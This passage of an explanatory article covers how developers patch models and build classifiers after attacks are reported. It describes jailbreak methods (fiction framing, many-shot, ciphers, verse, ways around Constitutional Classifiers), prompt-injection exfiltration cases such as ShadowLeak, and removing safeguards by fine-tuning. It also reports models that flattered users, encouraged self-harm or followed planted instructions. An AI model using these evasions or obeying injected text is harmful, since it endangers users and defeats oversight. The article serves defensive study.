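# Patching flaws and adding safeguards against specific attack techniques in released AI models

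## What can be fixed when an attack on an AI model is reported

Companies often change AI models after release because someone has reported an attack, which is a way to make a model do what its developer meant to prevent. The developer can patch the flaw that the attack depends on, or add a targeted safeguard that detects or blocks the attack technique (or a family of similar techniques) whether or not the flaw remains. Some developers do both. The choice affects how well the model withstands the next attack and how often it refuses users who mean no harm.

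The running example is an invented report. A user asks a chat model for a program that collects the passwords saved in a web browser and sends them to another computer, and the model refuses. The user then asks for a chapter of a thriller in which a hacker types out the same program line by line, and the model writes the chapter, including a working program. The user sends both prompts and both answers to the developer.

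The thriller request is a jailbreak, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes as an unusual way of prompting a model so as to bypass its safeguards. The CVE programme, which maintains the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, defines a "vulnerability" as a weakness in software, hardware or a service that someone can exploit to damage its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The thriller request does not fit this definition, because the chat service runs as before and nobody has read anybody else's data. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) therefore proposes a wider term, "flaw", for any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. From here on, "flaw" has this wider sense and also covers ordinary software bugs.

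### Three places where the flaw can sit

People often use models to examine other people's software, so a report may concern bugs in that software. For example, a user might get a model to find a security flaw in an open-source library, which is free code used in thousands of products. The library's maintainers can fix the flaw, but the model's developer cannot unless it also maintains the library. The fix doesn't make the model less capable of finding other flaws or more likely to refuse to look for them.

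This ambiguity mattered in the dispute over Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which began with a report by Amazon researchers. Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic had asked to review the report, writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and new code in which they had deliberately planted vulnerabilities. Someone who says "the flaw" in such a case is already patched could mean a flaw in the code or in the model.

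Patching third-party software is also slow, because the maintainers have to confirm the bug and write a fix, and then every user has to install it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company and about 50 partners search important software for vulnerabilities with the model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimated that by 22 May 2026 it had reported 530 serious bugs to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow its reports. In a later tally covering bugs of every severity, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects by 2 November, and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. The true share is probably higher, since maintainers sometimes fix a bug without announcing it. Firms that repair their own code move faster. Customers of one Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three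 weeks.

The flaw may also be in the ordinary code around the model. Besides the model, a chat product usually includes a browser, access to the user's files, and connectors, which are links to outside services such as email or a calendar. Programmers wrote this code as they would any other software, and it has the same kinds of bugs. If a faulty permission check lets one customer's session open another customer's files, an engineer at the company that runs the product can patch the flaw in the usual sense of the word, removing it by correcting the check.

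Companies that pay outsiders for bug reports tend to treat these faults separately from jailbreaks. Google's AI bug bounty programme of October 2025 pays for reports of attacks that alter a victim's account or leak sensitive data, but excludes jailbreaks and prompt injections, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. OpenAI (2026) also excludes jailbreaks from its public safety programme, though it runs private campaigns on some of them. It will consider flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Such steps exist for a faulty permission check but mostly not for the thriller request.

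A jailbreak exploits a flaw in the model's learned behaviour. Training sets the model's weights, the very large collection of numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. The weights contain no written rule such as "allow malicious programs in novels" that the developer could delete, so the developer can only train the model further and test whether the behaviour has changed. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks allows a higher rating for those that exploit "a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch".

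Moussouris goes further and argues that nobody can meaningfully fix the behaviour in the Amazon report, because the prompts asked the model to repair code, and a model that could not answer them would be worse at repairing code. This argument is persuasive when attackers and defenders want the same thing from the model. It is much weaker for the thriller request, because a novelist does not need a working password stealer. How far a developer can patch learned behaviour therefore depends partly on how much legitimate work relies on it.

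Some attacks involve both a model's learned behaviour and the code around the model. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that the model reads, and the model follows them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does.

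Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which a visitor to a website types part of a database command into a form and the database runs it. Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent remedy, because a model receives its instructions and the text it is given to read as one stream, with no built-in boundary between them. He advises limiting the damage with ordinary code. For instance, a system that reads email from strangers should have no access to tools that a stranger would not be allowed to use. The model may still follow an attacker's instructions, but the attacker gains less.

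Someone who finds an attack may not know which of these places is at fault, or whom to tell. Carnegie Mellon University describes a website, FLARE-AI, where anyone can use a single form to report a flaw to a model's developer, a platform that hosts models, a government agency or an independent body. The recipient then deals with the flaw or coordinates the work among the affected companies.

### Two answers to the invented report

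To patch the thriller flaw, the developer could write several hundred requests that wrap malicious programs in fiction, pair each with a suitable answer, such as a tense chapter that never shows the full code, and train the model on these pairs. If the training works, framing a request as fiction no longer gets the model to write the malicious program.

The developer could add a targeted safeguard without changing the model. A separate check would look for working malicious code inside stories and block the answer before it reaches the user. Without the check, the model would still write such a story.

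Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* draw nearly the same distinction for its products in general. A security vulnerability requires a fix, but an "abuse risk" is often inherent in a useful feature, so Google keeps the feature and adds protections against people exploiting it at scale.

Either response can fail against a variant, a changed form of the attack that still works after the original has been stopped. The user might ask for a stage play, write in another language, or request the program one function at a time. Safeguards that only match wording are especially weak. David C warns against filters that look for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", since an attacker can rephrase them in endless ways. To be useful, a targeted safeguard has to recognise the technique even in wording its builders never saw.

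### Classifiers, their errors, and layers

The usual tool for this is a classifier, a smaller automated system that runs alongside the main model during the conversation. It checks whether a request or an answer is harmful and can block it.

A classifier can let a harmful request through (a miss) or block a harmless one (a false positive), such as a novelist's question about how hackers talk. Harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones on a general service, so even a low rate of false positives affects many people. At a rate of one in a thousand, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day would block a thousand of them.

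Developers can set classifiers to block more harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get past, or the reverse. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin, and it made this band much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. A blocked request doesn't have to be refused. With Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, a handover known as a fallback.

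Defence in depth means using several safeguards, so that an attack must get past all of them. Besides classifiers, Anthropic lists access controls, safety training, and offline monitoring, in which the company reviews past use for signs of abuse. In the invented case, the retrained model might refuse the thriller request. If it complied, the classifier might catch the program in the answer, and if both failed, a later review might still lead the developer to close the account. Extra safeguards add less protection if they miss the same attacks.

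### What release changes

All of this assumes that the developer still controls the model, which depends on how it was released. A hosted model stays on computers that the developer or its partners run, and users send prompts to it over the internet. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download.

A developer can change a hosted model overnight for everyone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Developers can also reverse or loosen a hosted model's safeguards. Anthropic adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier after launch so that it blocks far fewer harmless questions.

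OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation for the open-weight gpt-oss models that after release it can neither add mitigations nor "revoke access". One of these models, gpt-oss-120b, is downloaded over three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but the old copies would still work. The owner of a vulnerable web server has a strong reason to install a patch, as the likely victim of an attack, but someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has a strong reason to keep the flawed version.

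Safeguards added to an open-weight model are also easy to remove. A classifier that accompanies downloaded weights is a separate program, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that anyone who holds the weights can trivially disable or bypass it. Refusals trained into the model are only slightly harder to remove, because the holder can fine-tune the model, or train it further on a small set of examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples and minutes of training are enough to remove safeguards. Researchers are working on models that resist this, but according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best methods for making a model unlearn harmful material withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Most of the useful work on open-weight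 models therefore has to happen before release, such as keeping hazardous material out of the training data.

The distinction between hosted and open-weight models is not absolute. A company that runs an open-weight model for its own customers can put a classifier in front of it that those customers cannot remove. Conversely, *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that researchers stripped the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that attackers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Still, an added safeguard can stay in place only where somebody other than the attacker runs the model, so the case for adding one mainly concerns hosted models.

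Suppose the developer in the invented report hosts its model and has retrained it to refuse the thriller request and every rewording the testers could think of. The developer could stop there, or it could also install the classifier to catch any variants the testers missed, which would block some harmless requests from novelists and programmers. Anthropic accepted a similar drawback when it added a classifier to Fable 5 that flags more routine coding work. Moussouris objects that such guardrails hinder people who defend software and leave the bugs unfixed.

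## How patches work and what they leave behind

Programmers follow a settled routine when they patch software. An engineer who receives a report first reproduces the fault on her own machine. She then finds and corrects the root cause, the mistake in the code without which the fault could not occur. Next she runs a regression test to check that the fault is gone and the rest of the program still works. Finally, the company distributes the new version to its users.

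Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, describes a flaw in FreeType, a library that programs such as the Chrome browser use to draw fonts. A font file can contain small images, each beginning with its width and height. FreeType copied these numbers into a space too small to hold large values, so a huge width could be recorded as a small one. It then reserved enough memory for a small image but read in the huge one. The excess data overwrote neighbouring memory, which can let an attacker take over the program.

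The flaw arose because FreeType didn't check the numbers before copying them. Its developers patched it in 2020 by moving a size check ahead of the copying. FreeType now rejects every oversized image at that point, however the attacker prepared it, and an engineer can confirm this by reading a few lines of code.

### Patching a model

Suppose the developer in the invented report wants to patch the thriller flaw. A single attempt isn't enough to reproduce it, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The developer might send the request 100 times and get a working password stealer in 80 of the answers.

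The developer patches the model by training it on examples, because the weights contain no faulty line to correct. Training adjusts the weights slightly, many times over, until the wanted answers become more likely. Some examples pair rewordings of the thriller request with safe answers. But the model uses the same weights to write harmless thrillers and programs, so the developer also includes ordinary requests from novelists and programmers, with full answers. Without these ordinary requests, the model might learn to refuse everything that mentions a hacker.

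Developers use the same method on a larger scale before release. The Indian Express reports that companies show a model thousands of requests it should not answer, and that the model only partly learns from them to recognise other forbidden requests.

A quicker option is to change the written instructions that the developer places before every conversation. The developer could add a sentence telling the model not to include working malicious code in fiction. This needs no training, but the sentence is just one more piece of text in the model's input, and the model may not follow it.

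The developer then tries the thriller request and its rewordings on the new version. The developer also runs a regression test on ordinary work to see whether the new version refuses more of it or does it worse than the old one. If the results are good enough, the developer switches users to the new version.

OpenAI has followed much the same steps for ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser in which the model can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a second model to play the attacker. This model writes a prompt injection, tries it on a simulation of the browser agent, studies the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the attack several times before finalizing it. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted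 email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

OpenAI trained the agent against attacks of this kind, giving priority to those that still worked, and moved all Atlas users to the retrained model. It also strengthened the safeguards around the model. The company did not publish attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much the patch helped. It says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reports that experts call the risks "a feature not a bug".

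Even a careful test of a model patch can only show that an attack rarely succeeds. Suppose the retrained model withholds the program in all of 300 trials. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The trials also cover only the wordings the testers thought of. Researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by writing their requests in elaborate verse, according to The Indian Express. Piercosma Bisconti, one of the researchers, said poetry was just one of many styles that would work. A developer can add poems to the training examples, but it cannot list every style in advance.

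Sometimes a developer leaves a known flaw in place. LayerX, a security company, found that Claude would attack a computer network if the user claimed to be testing the network's defences. LayerX told Anthropic, but the flaw was still there weeks later. The Indian Express points out that fixing it might also prevent companies from using Claude to defend their networks.

### Incomplete patches in ordinary software

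Software patches often fail too, even though engineers have a root cause to find. Some of the best evidence comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. It has also reviewed each year's known zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before users can get a fix.

In the 2020 review for Project Zero, Stone calls a patch correct if it completely stops attackers from exploiting the flaw, and comprehensive if it does so everywhere the flaw occurs, including in its variants. A complete patch has to be both. Six of the 24 zero-days that researchers detected in 2020 were closely related to already public flaws. For some of the six, the attacker had to change only a line or two of an earlier exploit.

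The share was higher in 2022. Stone (2022) found that at least nine of the 18 zero-days detected by mid-June were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. She judged that more complete patches and better regression tests could have prevented at least half of the 18. For the whole year, Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) counts 17 variants among 41 zero-days, or about 41 per cent.

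Vendors often block only the attack route described in the report they received. The FreeType developers had fixed a similar overflow in the same function in 2014, but they put the size check after the copying. According to Stone, checking the size before copying would have prevented the 2020 attack as well. Apple made a similar mistake with an iPhone patch that checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small.

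Other patches fail outright or stop working later. In 2019, Microsoft's first patch for an Internet Explorer flaw did not stop the exploit that had prompted it. One group of attackers exploited four very similar flaws in that browser within about two years. The developers of WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari browser, fixed a flaw in 2013 but accidentally undid the fix in 2016, and attackers were exploiting the flaw by 2022. Regression tests are meant to catch such accidents. A patch can also introduce a new flaw, as one did in Chrome in 2020.

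Project Zero counted exploited flaws, not patches, so these figures don't show that a quarter or a half of all patches are incomplete. They also don't prove that vendors became more careless between 2020 and 2022. Google suggests that defenders may also have become better at recognising variants, or that attackers may have used more of them. Some cases are debatable too. One Safari flaw from 2020 resembled a bug that a researcher had reported to Microsoft six years earlier, in a separate copy of the same very old font code. Stone is unsure whether anyone should have expected Apple to act on that report.

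Stone recommends that vendors make patches more complete by tracing the root cause, searching for similar flaws elsewhere, and showing the proposed patch to the person who reported the problem. She also wants them to study the attacker's technique and make it harder to reuse, which she says happens less often than patching. Browser makers have done some of this. Detected zero-days in browsers fell from 26 in 2021 to 15 in 2022, and Google attributes the drop partly to new defences that make flaws harder to exploit and partly to attackers moving to other targets.

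### Two data leaks in ChatGPT

Radware, a security company, found a data leak in ChatGPT in 2025 and then a variant that got around the fix. The first leak, which it named ShadowLeak, affected Deep Research, an agent that searches the web or a user's email and writes a report. An attacker could email the user hidden instructions, and the user didn't have to open the email for the attack to work. When the user later asked the agent to go through the inbox, the agent could follow those instructions and send private data to the attacker in a web address it opened.

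Radware (2025) reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. OpenAI had fixed it by early August and marked it resolved on 3 September, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. Radware said it had seen no sign of attackers using it.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it received them, without adding anything, even if told to. This closed the route that ShadowLeak had used to send data out, but it didn't stop the model from reading hidden instructions in an email and acting on them.

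Zvika Babo, who had helped find ShadowLeak, then worked out how to leak data without ChatGPT altering any address. He reported this variant, ZombieAgent, in September 2025. According to Radware (2026), the new flaw was in the guardrails meant to protect against prompt injection, and an attacker could also plant lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory and spread the attack to the victim's contacts. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December but that Radware did not explain how.

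In January 2026, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* described a broader rule for web addresses, without linking it to either leak. A separate program, with no access to anyone's conversations, collects public web addresses into an index. ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if it appears in the index. Otherwise the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to open it. An address that was already public is much less likely to contain one user's private data. OpenAI applies the same check to searches and page visits in Deep Research, and has since added other protections, including an optional Lockdown Mode.

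By Stone's standard, the first ShadowLeak fix was incomplete because a close variant of the attack still worked. But OpenAI, unlike the FreeType developers, had no way to write a complete patch. That would require a model that never follows instructions hidden in the material it reads, and nobody knows how to train one. OpenAI could restrict what the agent did after following such an instruction, but researchers could then look for gaps in the restriction. OpenAI describes the January rule as one of several layers, and warns that the rule does not make a web page's content trustworthy.

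### A blocked image prompt

A dispute over ChatGPT's images in June 2026 involved a much simpler variant. Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, slightly changed an instruction that was circulating widely online. ChatGPT responded with gory and sexualised pictures that the prompt hadn't asked for. The BBC reviewed examples made with GPT-5.4.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S\*\* Crime Scene' Images* reports that Mindgard told OpenAI about the problem in May and received an automated reply. The researchers believe OpenAI later tried to block the prompt, but they said minor changes got past the block. After the BBC's enquiries, OpenAI said it had introduced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt".

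The account of the first block comes from Mindgard, which sells AI security services. It's unclear whether the researchers also got past the later safeguards. A block that fails after small changes in wording was probably matching the prompt too closely. Mindgard made a similar complaint about an older problem, in which ChatGPT could put real people's faces on nude bodies. OpenAI said it had dealt with this, but the researchers produced a new example by another method.

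### The gap between a fix and its users

A finished patch may take months to reach the people who need it. This delay is well documented in phones, where several companies handle the code in turn. The chip designer ARM writes the driver (the software a phone uses to control a piece of hardware) for its Mali graphics processors. Google and the phone makers then have to include ARM's corrected driver in their own updates, and users have to install those updates.

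Beer (2022) describes five flaws in the Mali driver that a fellow Project Zero researcher found in June and July 2022. ARM fixed them in July and August. When Project Zero later checked its test phones with Mali chips, all were still vulnerable, and no phone maker's security bulletin mentioned the flaws. By then Project Zero had published the details, as it normally does 30 days after a fix.

Attackers take advantage of such delays. Another researcher reported a different Mali flaw in July 2022, and ARM released a fix in October. Google found attackers exploiting the flaw in November, but Android did not include the fix until April 2023. For a third Mali flaw the delay was 17 months, even though it was publicly known to be under attack from the start. Google notes that attackers could use these known flaws as if they were zero-days, since users had no patch to install. Publishing a fix can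 even help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the mistake.

The delay is much shorter for a hosted model because users have nothing to install. There can still be some delay, since companies often release a change to a few users first in case it causes problems. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* records that one OpenAI fix had reached 1 per cent of users on 22 April 2025, and that OpenAI said on 30 April that everyone had it. Users usually wait longer for the company to produce a fix than for the fix to reach them. OpenAI took about seven weeks to fix ShadowLeak and roughly three months to fix ZombieAgent, and users could not patch the service themselves in the meantime.

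Businesses that build products on a hosted model can lengthen the delay. Developers often let them stay on a particular version for a while so that their products don't change unexpectedly, but they may then miss a patch made by retraining. With open-weight models the delay may never end, because the old copies keep working.

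## How a safeguard against one technique is built

A developer that wants more than a patch can build a detector or a restriction. A detector examines requests or answers for signs of an attack and responds when it finds them. A restriction removes something the attack needs, such as access to the live web, without checking for an attack. The developer in the invented report would probably choose a detector, because the thriller request needs only the ability to ask for a story.

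### From a report to a working detector

The developer first reproduces the attack, as it would for a patch, and then changes one part of the prompt at a time to find which part the attack depends on. Suppose the prompt asks for a story in which a hacker writes a password stealer. If the model still writes the code when the character is a bored teenager, but refuses when the user stops asking for fiction, the detector has to recognise the fictional framing.

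A classifier trained on that single request might learn only its wording. The developer therefore gives the example to a language model and asks for hundreds of variants with different plots, languages and malicious programs. As when training a patch, the developer also adds harmless look-alikes, such as hacker scenes without working code and questions about how browsers store passwords.

The finished classifier scores each request or answer on how likely it is to be an attack. The developer picks a threshold, and the system acts on anything that scores above it.

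Instead of refusing, the system can send the request to a weaker model, which only makes sense if that model lacks the dangerous ability or reliably declines to use it. It can also alter the prompt, for instance by adding a warning, and let the main model answer. A third option is to let the answer through and mark the account for review, which suits attacks where one success does little harm but many would do a lot.

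Before letting the detector block requests, the developer can run it on real traffic and count what it would have blocked. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a month-long trial of this kind on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Once the detector is live, the developer looks for false positives in samples of blocked requests, and for missed attacks in new reports and reviews of past use. The developer can add each missed attack to the data for the next round of training. In June 2026 Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed their severity.

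### Learning from a single example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) named this approach in *Rapid Response* and measured how well it works. They proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block the whole family after seeing a few examples, rather than try to build a model that resists every jailbreak. They were responding to the poor record of fixed defences, some of which attackers had publicly broken within hours of release.

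The researchers took six known attack strategies and collected a small number of successful examples of each. A language model summarised the strategy behind an example and wrote attacks in the same style for other harmful goals, with 1,000 attempts per strategy. They mixed these attacks with harmless queries from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and used the mixture to retrain Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta that checks prompts before they reach the main model. They set the retrained classifier's threshold so that it would refuse about as many harmless queries as the original.

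They then tested it on attacks with new harmful goals. Some used a strategy in the same form as the examples, and others used a variant. One strategy was to write requests in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter along the alphabet, and its variant used Morse code. Another was to hide requests in a half-finished Python script or table, and its variant used an unfinished paragraph. Training on one example of each strategy cut the success rate of the original form by 99.6 per cent and that of the variants by 93.6 per cent, averaged over three main models.

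Much of the retrained classifier's effect came from the generated attacks. When the researchers trained the classifier on the bare examples alone, about 12 per cent of attacks across both test sets succeeded, compared with about 1.3 per cent with the full set of generated attacks. They also tried a simpler method in which a language model wrote text patterns for a filter. The filter cut the success of the original attacks more than fifteenfold, but its effect weakened far more on the variants than the retrained classifier's did.

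These results probably overstate how well the safeguard would work against real attackers, because the researchers chose the variants in advance, whereas an attacker can keep changing a prompt until something gets through. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method may design attacks around it. The low refusal rate is also weak evidence about look-alikes, since WildChat contains mostly ordinary conversations. The retrained classifier was also trained on WildChat queries, which the researchers think partly explains the low rate.

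Rapid response also depends on somebody noticing the attack in time. It works best against misuse that takes many exchanges, because the developer may be able to step in partway. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it may be inadequate when a single answer could cause substantial harm.

### A warning around the prompt

Anthropic had tried out safeguards against many-shot jailbreaking several months earlier. In this technique, the attacker fills a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the real question. With enough of these exchanges, the model tends to continue the pattern. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) links this to the way a model ordinarily learns a harmless task from examples in its prompt.

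Training the model to resist the attack only delayed it. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many Shot Jailbreaking*, explain why with a power law, which has roughly this form:

L(n) = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of invented exchanges, and L is the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer, which falls as the answer becomes more likely. C, α and K are constants the researchers estimate from tests. Training raised C but hardly changed α, so each extra exchange still made a harmful answer more likely. If α were 0.5, doubling C would mean the attacker needed four times as many exchanges for the same effect, which is not much of an obstacle when the model accepts prompts as long as several novels.

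Altering the prompt worked much better. The researchers placed written warnings about jailbreaks before and after the user's text, and the attack's success rate fell from 61 to 2 per cent. When they added examples of refusals instead, it fell only to 54 per cent.

The 2 per cent figure comes from a test of one category of harmful request, deception, using prompts with 205 invented exchanges. Anthropic described the successful methods in its announcement as classifying and modifying the prompt, but this test involved no classifier. The result is therefore evidence that warnings help, but not that software can reliably spot the attack. The researchers had not yet measured whether the warnings made the model less useful, and it isn't clear whether Anthropic used them in its products.

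In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) later tested further training and cleaning up the input, separately and together, and found that each helped incrementally.

### Detecting the technique or the harm

Some detectors target a technique, and others target a harm. A detector for many-shot jailbreaking would check for a long run of invented exchanges, whatever the final question is about. A detector for working malware would check for it however the user asked. In the invented report, the developer could train a classifier to recognise malicious requests disguised as fiction, or one to recognise password stealers in any context.

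A technique detector misses techniques it was not trained to detect. It can also block harmless requests with the same form, such as the prompts full of examples that many programmers write. A harm detector can catch a password-stealing program as easily in a stage play as in a thriller. But it may fail when the attacker disguises the program itself, and it hinders people whose jobs involve dangerous material.

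Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5 look mainly for harms, and Anthropic sorts the relevant requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited use** helps attackers far more than defenders. It includes ransomware and programs that steal data, so the password stealer belongs here.
- **High-risk dual use** includes breaking into a system to test its defences, and finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss.
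- **Low-risk dual use** includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find.
- **Benign use** includes debugging, installing patches and studying past vulnerabilities.

Anthropic wants to block everything in the first two categories. It blocks a large part of the third as a precaution, and regards any blocks in the fourth as probable false positives. It accepts that security professionals do high-risk work every day, and that they differ from criminals in who they are and whether they have permission. Anthropic can rarely verify either from a prompt, so it plans to keep blocking these requests until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

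### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that detects harmful content but is trained on many known attack techniques. Anthropic designed it to stop universal jailbreaks in requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

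The system starts from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules for what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the forbidden topics include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the permitted ones include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals.

A language model without safety training writes requests and answers on all these topics. Anthropic then makes more versions by translating them, paraphrasing them and combining them with known jailbreaks. It also gives a model descriptions of known techniques and asks it to invent new attacks. This resembles the method in *Rapid Response*, except that the developer generates attacks without waiting for a report of one. If a new danger appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new training data.

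Anthropic trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier reads the prompt and learns to block harmful requests, as well as attempts to set up a code that would make the answer unintelligible to anyone who had not seen the prompt.

The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes the threshold. Users don't have to wait for a complete answer, but they may see the start of one that the classifier then stops. During an early test, a bug in the surrounding code let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

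Attackers could exploit the fact that the output classifier did not see the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues describe prompts that scattered pieces of a harmful question through a computer program, where the input classifier missed them, and told the model to reassemble and answer the question. Other prompts told the model to use harmless-sounding names for dangerous chemicals, such as "food flavorings", so that the output classifier would not flag the answer.

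The 2026 successor therefore uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It can detect, for example, that the prompt uses a false name for a chemical.

Running a capable classifier on every exchange is expensive, so the final version works in two stages. A probe first checks everything. This is a simple formula that takes numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer, multiplies them by learned weights and adds them up. It averages the result over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word cannot stop an answer. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines their scores:

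final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In the trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because they only lead to a closer look.

Training the probe was difficult because it scores unfinished answers, but its training labels cover whole exchanges. The same harmless introduction to chemistry might lead to a school lesson in one example and a weapon recipe in another. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for that introduction towards 50 per cent.

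Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving each position in the text a weight that grows exponentially with its score, so training concentrates on the passages that look most harmful. The introduction can keep a low score in both examples, while a confident false alarm in the school lesson carries a heavy penalty.

### The threshold and the safety margin

Even with a good classifier, the developer has to choose a threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and chose the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts while keeping false positives within fixed limits. On longer WildChat conversations, for example, the classifiers could add no more than half a percentage point to the false positive rate.

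Suppose the developer in the invented report builds a classifier that scores cybersecurity requests from 0 to 100 and tests it on ten of them.

| Request | Harmful? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Explain what a firewall does | No | 2 |
| Correct the spelling on a login page | No | 5 |
| Explain how browsers store passwords | No | 18 |
| Write a scene in which a hacker boasts, without code | No | 27 |
| Find the security bug in my program | No | 38 |
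| Check my company's servers for outdated software | No | 46 |
| Write a "backup tool" that secretly uploads a colleague's passwords | Yes | 58 |
| Recover the passwords saved on my old laptop | No | 64 |
| Write a thriller chapter containing a working password stealer | Yes | 81 |
| Write ransomware | Yes | 97 |

With a threshold of 70, the classifier blocks the thriller and ransomware requests but misses the request for the fake backup tool. With a threshold of 50, it blocks all three harmful requests but also blocks the harmless one from the owner of the old laptop. No threshold classifies all ten requests correctly, because the laptop request scores higher than the backup tool request.

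At a threshold of 30, the classifier blocks two more harmless requests, the bug search and the server check, and no additional harmful ones. The lower threshold is useful only as a safety margin against attempts to get around the classifier. Suppose an attacker finds a wording that lowers any score by 20 points. The fake backup tool's score then falls from 58 to 38, which gets it past a threshold of 50 but not one of 30.

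Anthropic illustrates the idea with a diagram in which each row runs from benign to harmful requests. Row A shows an ordinary margin and row B the much larger one for Fable 5. The other rows show three kinds of jailbreak, each of which has an equivalent in the ten-request example with the threshold at 30:

- **A minor jailbreak (row C)** gets past the classifier but only reaches requests inside the margin. With the 20-point wording, the server check falls from 46 to 26, and the user gets help with a harmless task that the classifier would normally block.
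- **A narrow harmful jailbreak (row D)** unlocks one specific harmful behaviour. An attacker might find a description of the fake backup tool that lowers its score to 18 but does nothing for the thriller or the ransomware.
- **A universal jailbreak (row E)** unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. A wording that took 70 points off every score would let all three harmful requests through, including the ransomware at 27.

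A large margin also leads to more reported jailbreaks, because getting a blocked but harmless task past the classifier technically bypasses a safeguard. Anthropic classed the Amazon report on Fable 5 as a minor jailbreak of this kind.

Real jailbreaks lower scores by varying amounts. A reframing may lower a score a little, in which case the margin helps. But if the attacker writes in a cipher that the classifier cannot read, the score may drop almost to zero, and no tolerable margin would make up for that. The developer would have to train the classifier to recognise the cipher.

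Developers can also shrink the margin after launch, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier.

### Restrictions that remove the path

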